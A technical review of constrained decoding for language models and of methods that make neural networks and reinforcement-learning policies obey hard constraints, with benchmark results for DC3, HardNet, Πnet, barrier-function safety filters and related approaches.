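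*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 30 small programming problems and 6 sentence-parsing problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each. On one string-processing problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 for ordinary masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it got 69 right, compared with 363 for masking, because masking's bias happened to favour the most likely output. Removing that bias restores the model's own preferences, which helps only when they favour correct answers.

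*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp converges slowly because it can rule out an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the method as impractical for that reason.

Newer methods estimate c with less computation. The method in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) extends many partial outputs in parallel, reweighting them as they grow. It can approximate the language model with a hidden Markov model, which makes the sums tractable. It also meets the constraint within any given token limit, which ordinary masking cannot guarantee. *The Parser Already Knows* learns a correction from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. The correction depends only on the parser's existing summary of the text,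 so it takes little computation but is approximate.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with blanks, rather than generating text from left to right. In each round, they predict all the missing tokens at once and keep some of the predictions. Each position's probabilities don't depend on the tokens picked elsewhere in that round, so masking each position separately can't guarantee valid output. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so each position may hold a full stop, but independent choices can also produce "..".

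If each of two positions is "1" or "." with equal probability, a quarter of the outputs will be "..". The method that Dang and Ermon propose removes that combination and gives the other three a probability of one third each. Because the positions are independent, the method can compute these probabilities exactly, summing over valid completions by stepping through the states of the automaton one position at a time, much as in a hidden Markov model. A tree-shaped version cuts the number of sequential steps from the length of the text to roughly its logarithm.

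The result is exact only within each round, because the tokens kept in one round change the predictions for the next. Dang and Ermon acknowledge that sampling exactly from the model's overall distribution of valid outputs remains intractable. The method also works only with constraints that a finite automaton can express. On a function-calling benchmark, the method raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% with sampling, and added less than 5% to the running time.

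### Does a required format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues, drew attention to this question. According to *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), it reported that models did worse when reasoning inside a JSON structure than in ordinary text. The company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair to constrained decoding. In 2025, *CRANE*, by Banerjee and colleagues, added a theoretical reason for concern. According to Lee and colleagues, it proves that a model whose grammar allows only finitely many outputs, with no room for reasoning, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems, and researchers believe the class excludes many tasks that need a long chain of steps.

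When a format is required, the prompt asks for it and the mask enforces it. *Repair, Not Improvement*, an August 2026 paper by a different Lee, states that asking for JSON lowers accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average and that enforcing it lowers accuracy by about 1.6 more. Both figures come from *The Format Tax* (April 2026), where they are averages over four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) rather than for JSON alone, and over six open-weight models and three sets of problems in mathematics, science and logic.

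The results for JSON alone are somewhat worse. Across all the prompts Lee and colleagues tried, accuracy averaged 61.5% in free text, 56.4% when the prompt asked for JSON and 54.3% when a mask enforced it. Most of the drop therefore still came from the prompt, which lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, while the mask lowered it by another 2.1. Across all formats, they found a statistically significant change in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of those changes were already present without a mask.

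They suggest that a format changes how much the model writes before it answers. In 71% of their comparisons, the structured output was shorter than the free one, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the length changed most. Three of the four closed models they tested, all recent, lost little or nothing when asked for a format. But one of these, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of doing the calculation.

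Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite pattern on 200 grade-school mathematics problems, each run with five random seeds:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

In Verma's tests, asking for the format did little harm or even helped, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. Verma considers the middle result noisy. Qwen3-8B, the one model in both studies, lost 9.1 points on competition mathematics when Lee and colleagues asked it for JSON but gained 4.2 on Verma's easier problems. Difficulty may therefore explain part of why the studies disagree about the effect of the prompt. It doesn't explain Llama's 25-point loss under enforcement. That loss, like the XML case, suggests that an average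 is a poor guide to how a mask will affect a particular model.

Small set-up details can also produce a false effect. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because it was in a long-reasoning mode and most answers hit the token limit. The JSON constraint slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

The amount of reasoning a format allows seems to matter more than its syntax. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of hard mathematics problems when it reasoned in free text. It solved 51% when it only had to produce valid JSON, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 34% when the prompt included a long, detailed schema. When the interface forced it to answer through a function call, it wrote no reasoning and solved 10%.

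### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a mask can't reduce accuracy. Let w* be the correct answer, and suppose the constraint allows it. At each step, masking divides the probability of the next token of w* by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is at most 1. Therefore

P_mask(w*) = P(w*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ) ≥ P(w*)

The probability of the correct answer rises if the mask removes anything along its path and otherwise stays the same.

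This is compatible with the distortion Park and colleagues describe. Suppose, in the example with A and B, that each token has a single valid ending and the correct answer starts with B. The model produces the correct answer 10% of the time with or without a mask, so masking does no harm. Exact sampling would produce it 91.7% of the time. The proof compares masking with no constraint at all, while Park and colleagues compare it with the best possible use of the constraint.

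The proof counts every answer in the wrong format as wrong. This is reasonable if a program has to read the output, and masks do well on tests scored this way. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), the task was to produce JSON that fits a given schema. A general JSON grammar did better than no constraint, and a grammar for the specific schema did better still. Lee and colleagues instead tried to recover the answer even from badly formatted output. By that measure, a mask can lower the score, because it may replace a badly formatted correct answer with a well-formatted wrong one.

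The proof also assumes that the reasoning is fixed and that the mask applies only to the final answer. If the mask covers the reasoning too, it may remove good reasoning as well as bad, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that it could then help or hurt. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally improved, but one model did 6.6% worse on competition mathematics.

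In a test of the proof, models joined the last letters of four names in free text, and their answers were then extracted with and without a mask that required exactly four letters. The mask raised accuracy for all six models in this comparison, for instance from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The length rule contributed more consistently than the format alone because it gave the decoder information about the answer.

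Both groups therefore recommend letting the model reason freely before imposing the format. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second call. Compared with answering directly in the required format, this raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 2. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that needs only one call, switches the mask on once the reasoning is complete, and adds fewer than 15 tokens.

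### Training a model to follow the format

Training can also teach a model to follow a format, just as a soft penalty discourages violations. Tuccio and colleagues mention an earlier method that rewards a model when a validator accepts its JSON. Such training makes valid output more likely but not certain, and testing can't establish certainty either. Even after 200 valid outputs in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%. Maninger and colleagues also decided against training because the specifications of web services keep changing. What a model has learned goes out of date, while software can generate new constraints from the new specification.

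Training can also be combined with masking. GrammarRL keeps the mask on and trains the model to write better under it. For each input, the model generates several valid outputs. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output by how probable it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others for the same input, and it requires no correct answers. The scores use unmasked probabilities because a mask can give a high probability to an output that would be very unlikely without it.

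Tuccio and colleagues tried this on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in translation into written sign-language notation, classification of scientific papers and finding names in text. Scores were on average 9.8 points higher than with greedy decoding under the same mask. Training with only one of the two rewards sometimes made results worse than they were without training.

The example with A and B shows why the combination makes sense. Suppose training raises the chance of a valid ending after A from 0.01 to 0.9. Outputs that start with A then make up 89% of the model's valid outputs, and masking picks A 90% of the time, so the distortion almost disappears. But without the mask, 9% of outputs would still be invalid.

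## Benchmarks on fixed problems

A numerical output can break a rule slightly or badly, whereas a text either fits a grammar or doesn't. An output that obeys every rule can still be a poor answer. Benchmarks for numerical outputs therefore measure violations, the quality of the answer and usually computing time. In the experiments below, researchers fixed the inputs and constraints in advance, and no output affected a later input.

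### Constrained training on human poses

In 2017, Márquez-Neila and colleagues compared penalties with constrained training of the weights. They trained a small network on 80% of 162,008 images of people walking to predict the three-dimensional positions of 17 joints. Six symmetry constraints required the upper arms, forearms, thighs and calves to be equally long on both sides, the shoulders to be equally far from the chest, and the hips to be equally far from the pelvis.

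Constrained training replaced each gradient step with a larger calculation. It approximated the constraints as linear at the current weights, then solved for a weight change that would satisfy those linear constraints exactly.

The best results came from a penalty combined with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each weight. The best constrained method came close, but it did not fully meet the constraints even on the training images. A training step took 0.8 to 1.6 seconds with the penalty and 3 to 103 seconds with constraints. On average, constrained training was 10 to 100 times slower.

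Márquez-Neila and colleagues blame the number of constraints. Six rules on each of many thousands of images are far too many to enforce in one step, so they enforced the rules on only 128 random images at each step, or on the 16 with the worst violations. A step that repaired those images could break the rules on others. The linear constraints from different images can also be nearly dependent, meaning they point in almost the same direction and may slightly contradict each other.

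Near-dependence is harmful because it can make steps very large. Suppose a point must lie on two circles of radius 10, centred at (0, 0) and (0.1, 0.01), and it starts at (12, 0), about 2 units from each. Linearising the constraints gives two almost parallel lines that cross near (10, −119), so a step that satisfies both moves the point about 119 units. In a similar example, Márquez-Neila and colleagues found that repeating the step with the same two circles eventually leads to a point where they meet, while switching to a new pair each time makes the path erratic. They then tried 200 nearly identical spheres in 1,000,000 dimensions, enforcing 20 random ones per step. The penalty reduced the violations much further and more smoothly, while constrained steps often increased the violations of the constraints being enforced.

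This result is evidence against constrained training but not against built-in layers, because none of the networks had one. A built-in layer would handle one pose at a time and have to meet only that pose's six constraints. It therefore wouldn't need changing subsets of constraints, and constraints from other images couldn't interfere.

### Learning the rules of a small Sudoku

A test of OptNet, the quadratic-program layer, used 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, in which each row, column and 2 × 2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The training data contained 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, but not the rules. The layer always returned a non-negative y with Ay = b, and training had to find values of A and b that expressed the rules.

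OptNet learned most of the rules in its first three passes through the data. On 1,000 new puzzles, it did much better than an ordinary network with ten convolutional layers, which fit the training puzzles but generalized poorly. The test is evidence that a layer of the right form helps a network learn rules. It doesn't measure how well a layer enforces rules that an engineer already knows. A conventional program that has the rules solves such puzzles easily.

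### The DC3 test problems

Several later comparisons use a set of problems that Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), in *DC3*, created for known constraints:

minimize ½ yᵀQy + pᵀy
subject to Ay = x and Gy ≤ h

Only x changes between instances. The network receives x and must output a good y. The standard version has 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. The training loss includes the objective, so training needs no solved examples. A non-convex version replaces pᵀy with pᵀ sin y, where the sine applies to each entry of y.

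Donti and colleagues draw the entries of A and G at random and each entry of x from the range −1 to 1. They then set each limit hᵢ to the largest value that entry i of GA⁺x can take when the entries of x are in that range. The point A⁺x therefore meets every constraint, although it is usually not the best solution.

On the non-convex problems, DC3's outputs had no violations to two decimal places, and its objective value was about 8% worse than that of a conventional solver. A network trained with penalties met the inequalities, but its largest equality error averaged 0.35.

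DC3 depends on both a soft penalty in its training loss and a built-in correction of its output. When Donti and colleagues removed the penalty, the largest inequality violation averaged 15.21 even after the correction steps. When they kept the penalty but left the correction steps out of training, the violation fell to 0.01, but the objective was −0.29, much worse than the full method's −10.66 and the solver's −11.59.

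Another test of DC3 used a 57-node power grid, where the task is to decide how much each generator should produce. On 97 of 100 test cases, DC3's objective value was on average 0.22% worse than the solver's. On the other three, it was up to 5.5% better because the outputs slightly violated the constraints, so the objective value alone can make an infeasible answer look good.

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on the non-convex problems with their own random matrices. Their results, averaged over five runs, were:

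| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Equalities violated | Largest equality error | Time on test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | −27.43 | 50 of 50 | 15.1 | 0.3 ms | 78 s |
| Penalty | −13.13 | 50 of 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 ms | 78 s |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 0.0 | 9.6 ms | 3,607 s |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 0.0 | 6.7 ms | 1,344 s |
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0 | 0.0 | 1,182 ms | none |

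The penalty-trained network met all the inequalities but missed all 50 equalities. The misses averaged 0.1, too large to be rounding errors when the entries of x have an average size of 0.5. A squared penalty usually stops short of the exact value that an equality requires, whereas an approximate answer can still satisfy an inequality if it leaves some margin.

HardNet also gave better solutions, with an objective 1.3% worse than the solver's, compared with 8% for the penalty network. But it took 17 times as long to train. HardNet's formula can't handle more rows of constraints than outputs, and this benchmark happens to suit it, with exactly 100 of each.

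### Larger problems and generic solvers

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on the same kinds of problem and added a set of problems ten times as large, each with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. They compared Πnet with DC3 and with a generic QP layer from JAXopt, a software library whose solver runs on a GPU. They counted an output as a success if it violated no constraint by more than 10⁻³ and its objective was at most 5% worse than the solver's.

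On the non-convex problems, Πnet succeeded on the vast majority of instances at both sizes after 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. DC3 trained for 1,000 epochs, but on the large problems its constraint violations were too large and its objective values too poor for practical use. Its training diverged on those problems with default settings, and Grontas and colleagues had to reduce the step size of its correction to 10⁻⁸ to prevent this. They also tried 50 correction steps instead of 10, and a lower penalty weight, but Πnet still performed better.

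The generic layer did better than DC3 and worse than Πnet. Grontas and colleagues trained it for only 12 epochs to save time, which still took about 14 hours on the large problems. The short training may explain much of the difference in quality from Πnet. Zhu, Zhang and Hou later trained the generic layer for 50 epochs on the small non-convex problems (*Convex-SKM-Net*, 2026). Its objective was then on average 0.39% worse than the solver's, close to the 0.33% they measured for Πnet.

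The CVXPY layers and Πnet also reached almost the same objective on the small problems after 25 epochs each, but training took about ten minutes with the CVXPY layers and four seconds with Πnet on a GPU. The main benefit of a specialized layer is therefore speed, which can determine whether training is practical.

Once trained, Πnet took 0.28 seconds for a batch of 1,024 large non-convex problems. The generic layer took 19 seconds, and the conventional solver, which handled the problems one at a time, took about three hours. A conventional solver can be faster on easier problems. For a single small convex problem, Πnet took 5.5 milliseconds, while the solver OSQP took 1.9, or 0.6 when it could reuse calculations from earlier problems.

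Small differences in running time depend heavily on software and settings. For a single small non-convex problem, Grontas and colleagues measured 1.9 milliseconds for DC3 and 5.6 for Πnet. Zhu and colleagues used the same model of GPU but found Πnet faster, at 0.64 milliseconds compared with 3.0 for DC3. The solver's times vary even more, with Grontas and colleagues reporting medians of 0.033 and 0.97 seconds on the small non-convex problems in two separate comparisons.

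### Faster layers in 2026

Zhu and colleagues' Convex-SKM-Net layer handles curved convex constraints by replacing each with a linear constraint that every feasible point also meets. It corrects the largest violations together, then recalculates the linear constraints at the new point. The corrections mainly require matrix products, which GPUs compute quickly.

The layer can also learn how to divide a correction among the outputs. In the budget example, if it has learned to cut the first item three times as much as the second, it cuts them by 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 0.2 each, and returns (0.6, 0.4). On the small non-convex problems, learning this division reduced the average gap to the solver's objective from 0.245% to 0.190%.

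Zhu and colleagues report that their layer, Convex-SKM-Net, was up to 144 times faster than Πnet on planning problems for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They ran Πnet for 400 steps on every input, the lowest number they tried that made every output feasible at all three planning horizons. Πnet then took 76 to 304 milliseconds per problem, compared with 5 to 20 milliseconds for the commercial solver MOSEK and 0.9 to 3.1 milliseconds for Convex-SKM-Net. Convex-SKM-Net was therefore five to nine times faster than MOSEK, which is a more useful comparison for an engineer who could use the solver instead. All 3,000 of its test outputs met the constraints to within 10⁻³, with average gaps below 0.24%.

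The contrast was larger on a convex approximation of the power-flow problem for a 300-node grid. Πnet took 21 seconds per instance, MOSEK 0.41 seconds and Convex-SKM-Net about 0.02 seconds. Zhu and colleagues ran Πnet, a competing method, themselves, and its designers might have tuned it better. Even so, the result shows that a layer can be slower than the solver it is supposed to replace.

Another of their experiments tests whether a network should train with its layer in place. The problems have 100 variables, 50 equalities and 100 quadratic inequalities. Zhu and colleagues either trained the network through a layer, or trained it with a penalty and attached the layer afterwards. They included SnareNet, another layer from 2026. The average gaps to the best objective were:

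| Layer | Trained through the layer | Layer attached afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SnareNet | 0.159% | 3.963% |
| Πnet | 0.040% | 3.942% |
| Convex-SKM-Net | 0.012% | 3.942% |

Every output in the table met the constraints to within 10⁻⁴, so the layers differed only in the quality of their solutions. When the network had trained with only a penalty, all three layers moved its outputs to feasible points of similar quality. Training through the layer reduced the gap by a factor of 25 or more.

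Each result comes from a single training run, and the benefit of joint training is sometimes smaller. On the 300-node grid, the gap was 0.041% with the layer attached after training and 0.037% with joint training. That network had gone through earlier training, so its raw outputs were probably close to good feasible points.

### Two hundred nonlinear constraints

Wang and colleagues tested their DiffSlack layer on a more difficult kind of constraint. Their network plans a vehicle's path as 40 waypoints, subject to 120 inequalities for collisions, 40 for curvature and 40 for waypoint spacing. Each of the 20,000 test scenarios contains eight randomly generated obstacles.

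| Method | Collision-free paths | Time per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an optimization-based planner | 36.3% | 0.0002 s |
| Imitation with a penalty | 72.7% | 0.0002 s |
| ENFORCE | 84.1% | 0.11 s |
| DC3, 100 correction steps | 86.4% | 0.20 s |
| DiffSlack | 93.8% | 0.10 s |
| Optimization-based planner | 82.4% | 1.5 s |
| Search-based planner | 98.8% | 12.3 s |

Adding the penalty to plain imitation doubled its success rate, and DiffSlack raised the rate by another 21 percentage points. DiffSlack took about 500 times as long as the penalty network but was still much faster than the conventional planners.

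The 21-point difference comes partly from the training signals, which were not the same for the two networks. The penalty network imitated paths from the optimization-based planner, while DiffSlack learned from a coarse map that assigns low values near a good route and high values near obstacles. Wang and colleagues therefore tested both kinds of enforcement with both signals. The layer gave a higher success rate than the penalty with either signal. It also reduced the difference in success rate between the two signals by about 83%.

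DiffSlack still failed in 6.2% of scenarios, or about 1,240 of the 20,000. Some paths may break the constraints when the layer reaches its limit of 50 steps. The constraints are also approximate, because the layer represents the vehicle as three circles and smooths the outlines of the obstacles, while the final test checks for collisions with the vehicle's exact rectangle.

### Familiar inputs and known rules

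The test inputs in these experiments closely resemble the training inputs. Donti and colleagues draw both from the same range, and Wang and colleagues generate all their scenarios in the same way and then split them into training and test sets. Low violations on such a test do not show that a penalty-trained network will satisfy the constraints on other kinds of input. HardNet's formula gives feasible outputs for any input that meets its assumptions, but its solutions may be much worse on inputs unlike the training data. Layers that stop after a fixed number of steps may also produce infeasible outputs on such inputs, because a raw output far outside the feasible set may need more steps than any test input did.

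Researchers also made sure that every instance had a feasible solution. Wang and colleagues left a safety margin around each obstacle so that at least one path would exist. The DC3 problems have 100 variables and 100 constraints in random directions, so some y gives Ay and Gy any chosen values, and a feasible point exists even for an x far outside the training range. Such benchmarks can't show what a layer returns when its constraints conflict, or whether the system around it would detect the conflict.

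Except in the Sudoku test, the correct constraints were also known in advance. In the DC3 problems, the layer enforces the same A, G and h that the researchers use to measure violations. If an engineer entered the wrong limit in h, the layer would enforce it, and a check against the same h would still show zero violations.

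## Experiments in feedback control

Each action a controller takes changes the state in which it has to choose the next one. Limiting each action separately, for instance with a top speed, is therefore not enough to keep a robot safe. The robot can meet every constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating one later, like a car that is too close to a wall to brake in time.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) include in *FAITH* a simple simulation of an object moving along a line. The object must stay within 1 unit of the centre, and its acceleration can't exceed 1. They drew 4,096 random starting positions and speeds, all within the permitted range. In 350 cases, the object was already moving too fast to stop in time.

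In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) define an action as verified if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one verified action. A system that starts in a state with a verified action can keep choosing verified actions until the run ends. The check may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as its model covers everything the real system might do.

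### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns this requirement into a condition on the present action. It is a function h of the state q that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary of the safe region and negative outside it. For a system whose action v is a velocity, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, write the condition as

∇h(q) · v ≥ −α · h(q)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so h can't fall at the boundary. h is a control barrier function only if every state also has at least one action that meets the condition.

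A safety filter based on h solves a small QP at every step to find the permitted action nearest to the one that the policy proposes:

minimize ½‖v − v_policy‖²
subject to ∇h(q) · v ≥ −α · h(q)

With a single linear constraint, the solution has a formula, as in HardNet.

Suppose a robot is 4 metres from a wall, h is the size of the gap, and α is 0.5 per second. If the robot approaches at speed s, the gap changes at a rate of −s, so the condition is −s ≥ −0.5 · 4, or s ≤ 2. The filter cuts a proposed speed of 3 metres per second to 2 and leaves a proposed speed of 1 unchanged. It doesn't affect movement along the wall. The speed limit falls as the gap shrinks, reaching 1 metre per second at 2 metres from the wall.

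If the filter acted continuously, the robot would never reach the wall, but a real filter acts at intervals. With an update every 0.1 seconds, at least 95% of the gap to the wall remains after each step. With an update every 3 seconds, the robot could travel 6 metres between updates and crash. Yang and colleagues prove that the error from using the continuous condition in discrete steps approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

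The calculation also assumes that the sensor measures the gap correctly and that the robot can change speed instantly. With α = 0.5, following the falling speed limit from 4 metres requires braking at 1 metre per second squared, which is easy. With α = 3, the limit would be 12 metres per second and the robot would have to brake at 36 metres per second squared, far more than ordinary brakes can deliver. Zhang and colleagues tested a barrier function that ignored the acceleration limit in their task. Of the runs that could be safe, 99.95% were safe with α = 0.5 and none were with α = 3.

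Researchers have since adapted barrier functions to language models, but Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable h is hard to find even for robots, particularly when obstacles move. A predictive safety filter doesn't need an h. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The system takes the first action, and the filter searches again from the new state. This takes more computation at each step than a barrier function does. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses such a filter for a small drone.

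### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits the expected total cost of a run, often through Lagrangian training. If G is the return (the total reward of a run), C the total cost of its violations and c the limit, the policy learns to maximize

E[G] − λ · (E[C] − c)

If a crash costs 1 and c is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint.

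The multiplier rises only after the policy has violated a constraint. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore consider methods that rely on it unsuitable for training directly on physical robots. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the main advantage of these methods is that they need no model of the system, whereas a provable guarantee always requires one.

Using a pendulum and a simulated drone, Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of built-in constraint: replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, projecting it onto the safe set, and masking unsafe actions before one is chosen. All three kept the system safe. Replacement, the simplest, performed best on average over five learning algorithms. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the safety check intervened improved performance further.

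In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared filters with Lagrangian training directly. They report the following average numbers of violations over five runs:

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose control | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
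| Barrier-function filter | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Switch to a fallback controller | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Lagrangian method did no better than using no safety method. But its return on the drone task was zero, so training evidently failed there, and those figures are weak evidence of how a well-tuned version would perform. The barrier-function filter, nominally a hard constraint, also allowed many violations. A valid barrier function, an accurate model and short enough time steps would together have prevented them, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

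Cao and colleagues propose AutoSafe, a method that executes a weighted average of the policy's action and a fallback controller's action. The weight on the fallback rises smoothly from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. They made the change gradual because a sudden switch interferes with learning. Once the fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the policy gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

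One experiment compared AutoSafe with sudden switching to a fallback controller on the cart-pole task, in which a cart balances a pole. The fallback always steered the cart to position 0, while the task rewarded reaching a target 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. With sudden switching and a target of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, interventions became rarer at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, and learning stalled. With AutoSafe, the weight on the fallback kept falling.

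### The filter in the environment or in the policy

A projection can remove the information that the policy needs, even though it doesn't discard the policy's action completely. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse how this depends on where an engineer puts the filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

The learning algorithms in these experiments train two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts the return. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's prediction. If the filter is in the environment, the critic learns what return follows each proposed action, and the algorithm needs no changes. If the filter is in the policy, it becomes the actor's last layer, so the critic evaluates only corrected actions and gradients pass back through the projection.

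In the wall example, proposals of 3, 5 and 10 metres per second all become 2, so they lead to the same next state and reward, and therefore the same return. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It affects all unsafe actions that lie perpendicularly outward from the same boundary point. At a corner of the safe set, it affects a cone of unsafe actions.

Suppose the best speed is 1 and the filter limits speed to 2. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic predicts the same return for every proposal above 2, so the actor gets no gradient toward lower speeds. If the filter is in the policy instead, the critic assigns a higher value to 1 than to 2, but the projection's Jacobian is zero above the limit, so the critic's gradient doesn't reach the actor. This gradient loss affects projection layers in general.

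Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether one treats the filter as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both cases, the policy outputs an action, the filter corrects it and the system moves to its next state, so every policy in one arrangement has a counterpart in the other with the same return.

For some algorithms, such as A2C, even the training updates are identical. In A2C, the actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the critic estimates the values of states only. The update uses rewards, these values and the probability of the proposed action, none of which depends on where the filter is.

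The arrangements differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose actor outputs a single action and whose critic judges actions. The critic is only an approximation, so it may still have a useful slope beyond the boundary, where a perfect critic would be flat. The projection's Jacobian, by contrast, always removes the same directions from the gradient. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected gradient loss to do more damage with the filter in the policy.

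A penalty on the correction can restore the missing signal. If the filter is in the environment, one subtracts w · ‖u − u_safe‖² from the reward, where u is the proposed action and u_safe the corrected one. If the filter is in the policy, changing the reward can't fix the Jacobian, so the penalty has to be added to the actor's loss. The simplest version penalizes only the current correction. Like the penalty in ENFORCE, it pulls the proposed action only as far as the boundary, here from 3 metres per second towards 2.

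Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the sum of all future penalties. A proposed speed of 2 metres per second needs no correction now, but it brings the robot closer to the wall, where later proposals may need one. The penalty critic can therefore lower the proposed speed to less than 2 metres per second.

They tested all the versions on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a drone, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each had seven training runs. The average returns with TD3 were as follows, with higher values (closer to zero) being better:

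| Version | Pendulum | Drone | Obstacles | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| The same, with penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Filter in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| The same, penalty on current correction | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| The same, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, the filter in the policy did much worse on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. Adding either penalty improved its performance on every task. In statistical tests, at least one of the two penalized versions always matched or outperformed the penalized filter in the environment.

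The results with a penalty are the best from four values of w, which gives those versions some advantage over the ones without a penalty. The returns also varied widely, so small differences mean little. But the improvement from adding a penalty to the filter in the policy was large on several tasks, and the theory predicts it.

The penalty critic did better than the simpler penalty where the best actions lie inside the safe set, as in the balancing tasks. It did worse in the obstacle task, where the shortest safe path runs along the boundary and moving further inside has no benefit.

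Training took 3 to 12 times as long with the filter in the policy as with the filter in the environment, because the CVXPY layer had to differentiate a projection at each step. Faster layers such as Πnet may reduce this difference. Until they do, putting the filter in the environment is a reasonable default, and Markgraf and colleagues recommend it especially where a suitable penalty weight is hard to find.

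### Removing the filter after training

A policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it. Yang and colleagues measured this in a simulated task where a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with a filter, with a safety term in the reward, with both, or with neither, and tested them in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
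|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained with no safety method. This makes sense because the filter had prevented the policy's mistakes from having consequences. In the wall example, that policy could propose 10 metres per second throughout training and never crash.

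The reward term penalises the policy for unsafe proposals, even when they are corrected before the robot acts. One part depends on how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the other on the size of the correction. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second when the limit is 2, the first part is −1 and the second is exp(−1²/0.5²) − 1, or about −0.98. Together they reduce the reward by nearly 2 points before weighting.

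Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with both a filter and a reward term can work without the filter. They deployed such policies on a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, while a policy trained without the safety method stumbled on those stairs. But in simulation, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Policies trained with the reward term alone did almost as well without a filter, so the filter mainly helped by preventing violations during training. The combination had a clearer advantage when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, scoring 91.7% compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone.

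Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, also use a filter only in training, but without adding its penalty to the main loss. Their network learns to drive a simulated racing car by imitating an expert. After each imitation step, it takes several safety steps, which pull its actions towards their projections onto the safe set. The results without a filter, for the best penalty weight and the recommended version of their method, were:

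| Training | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation plus penalty | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

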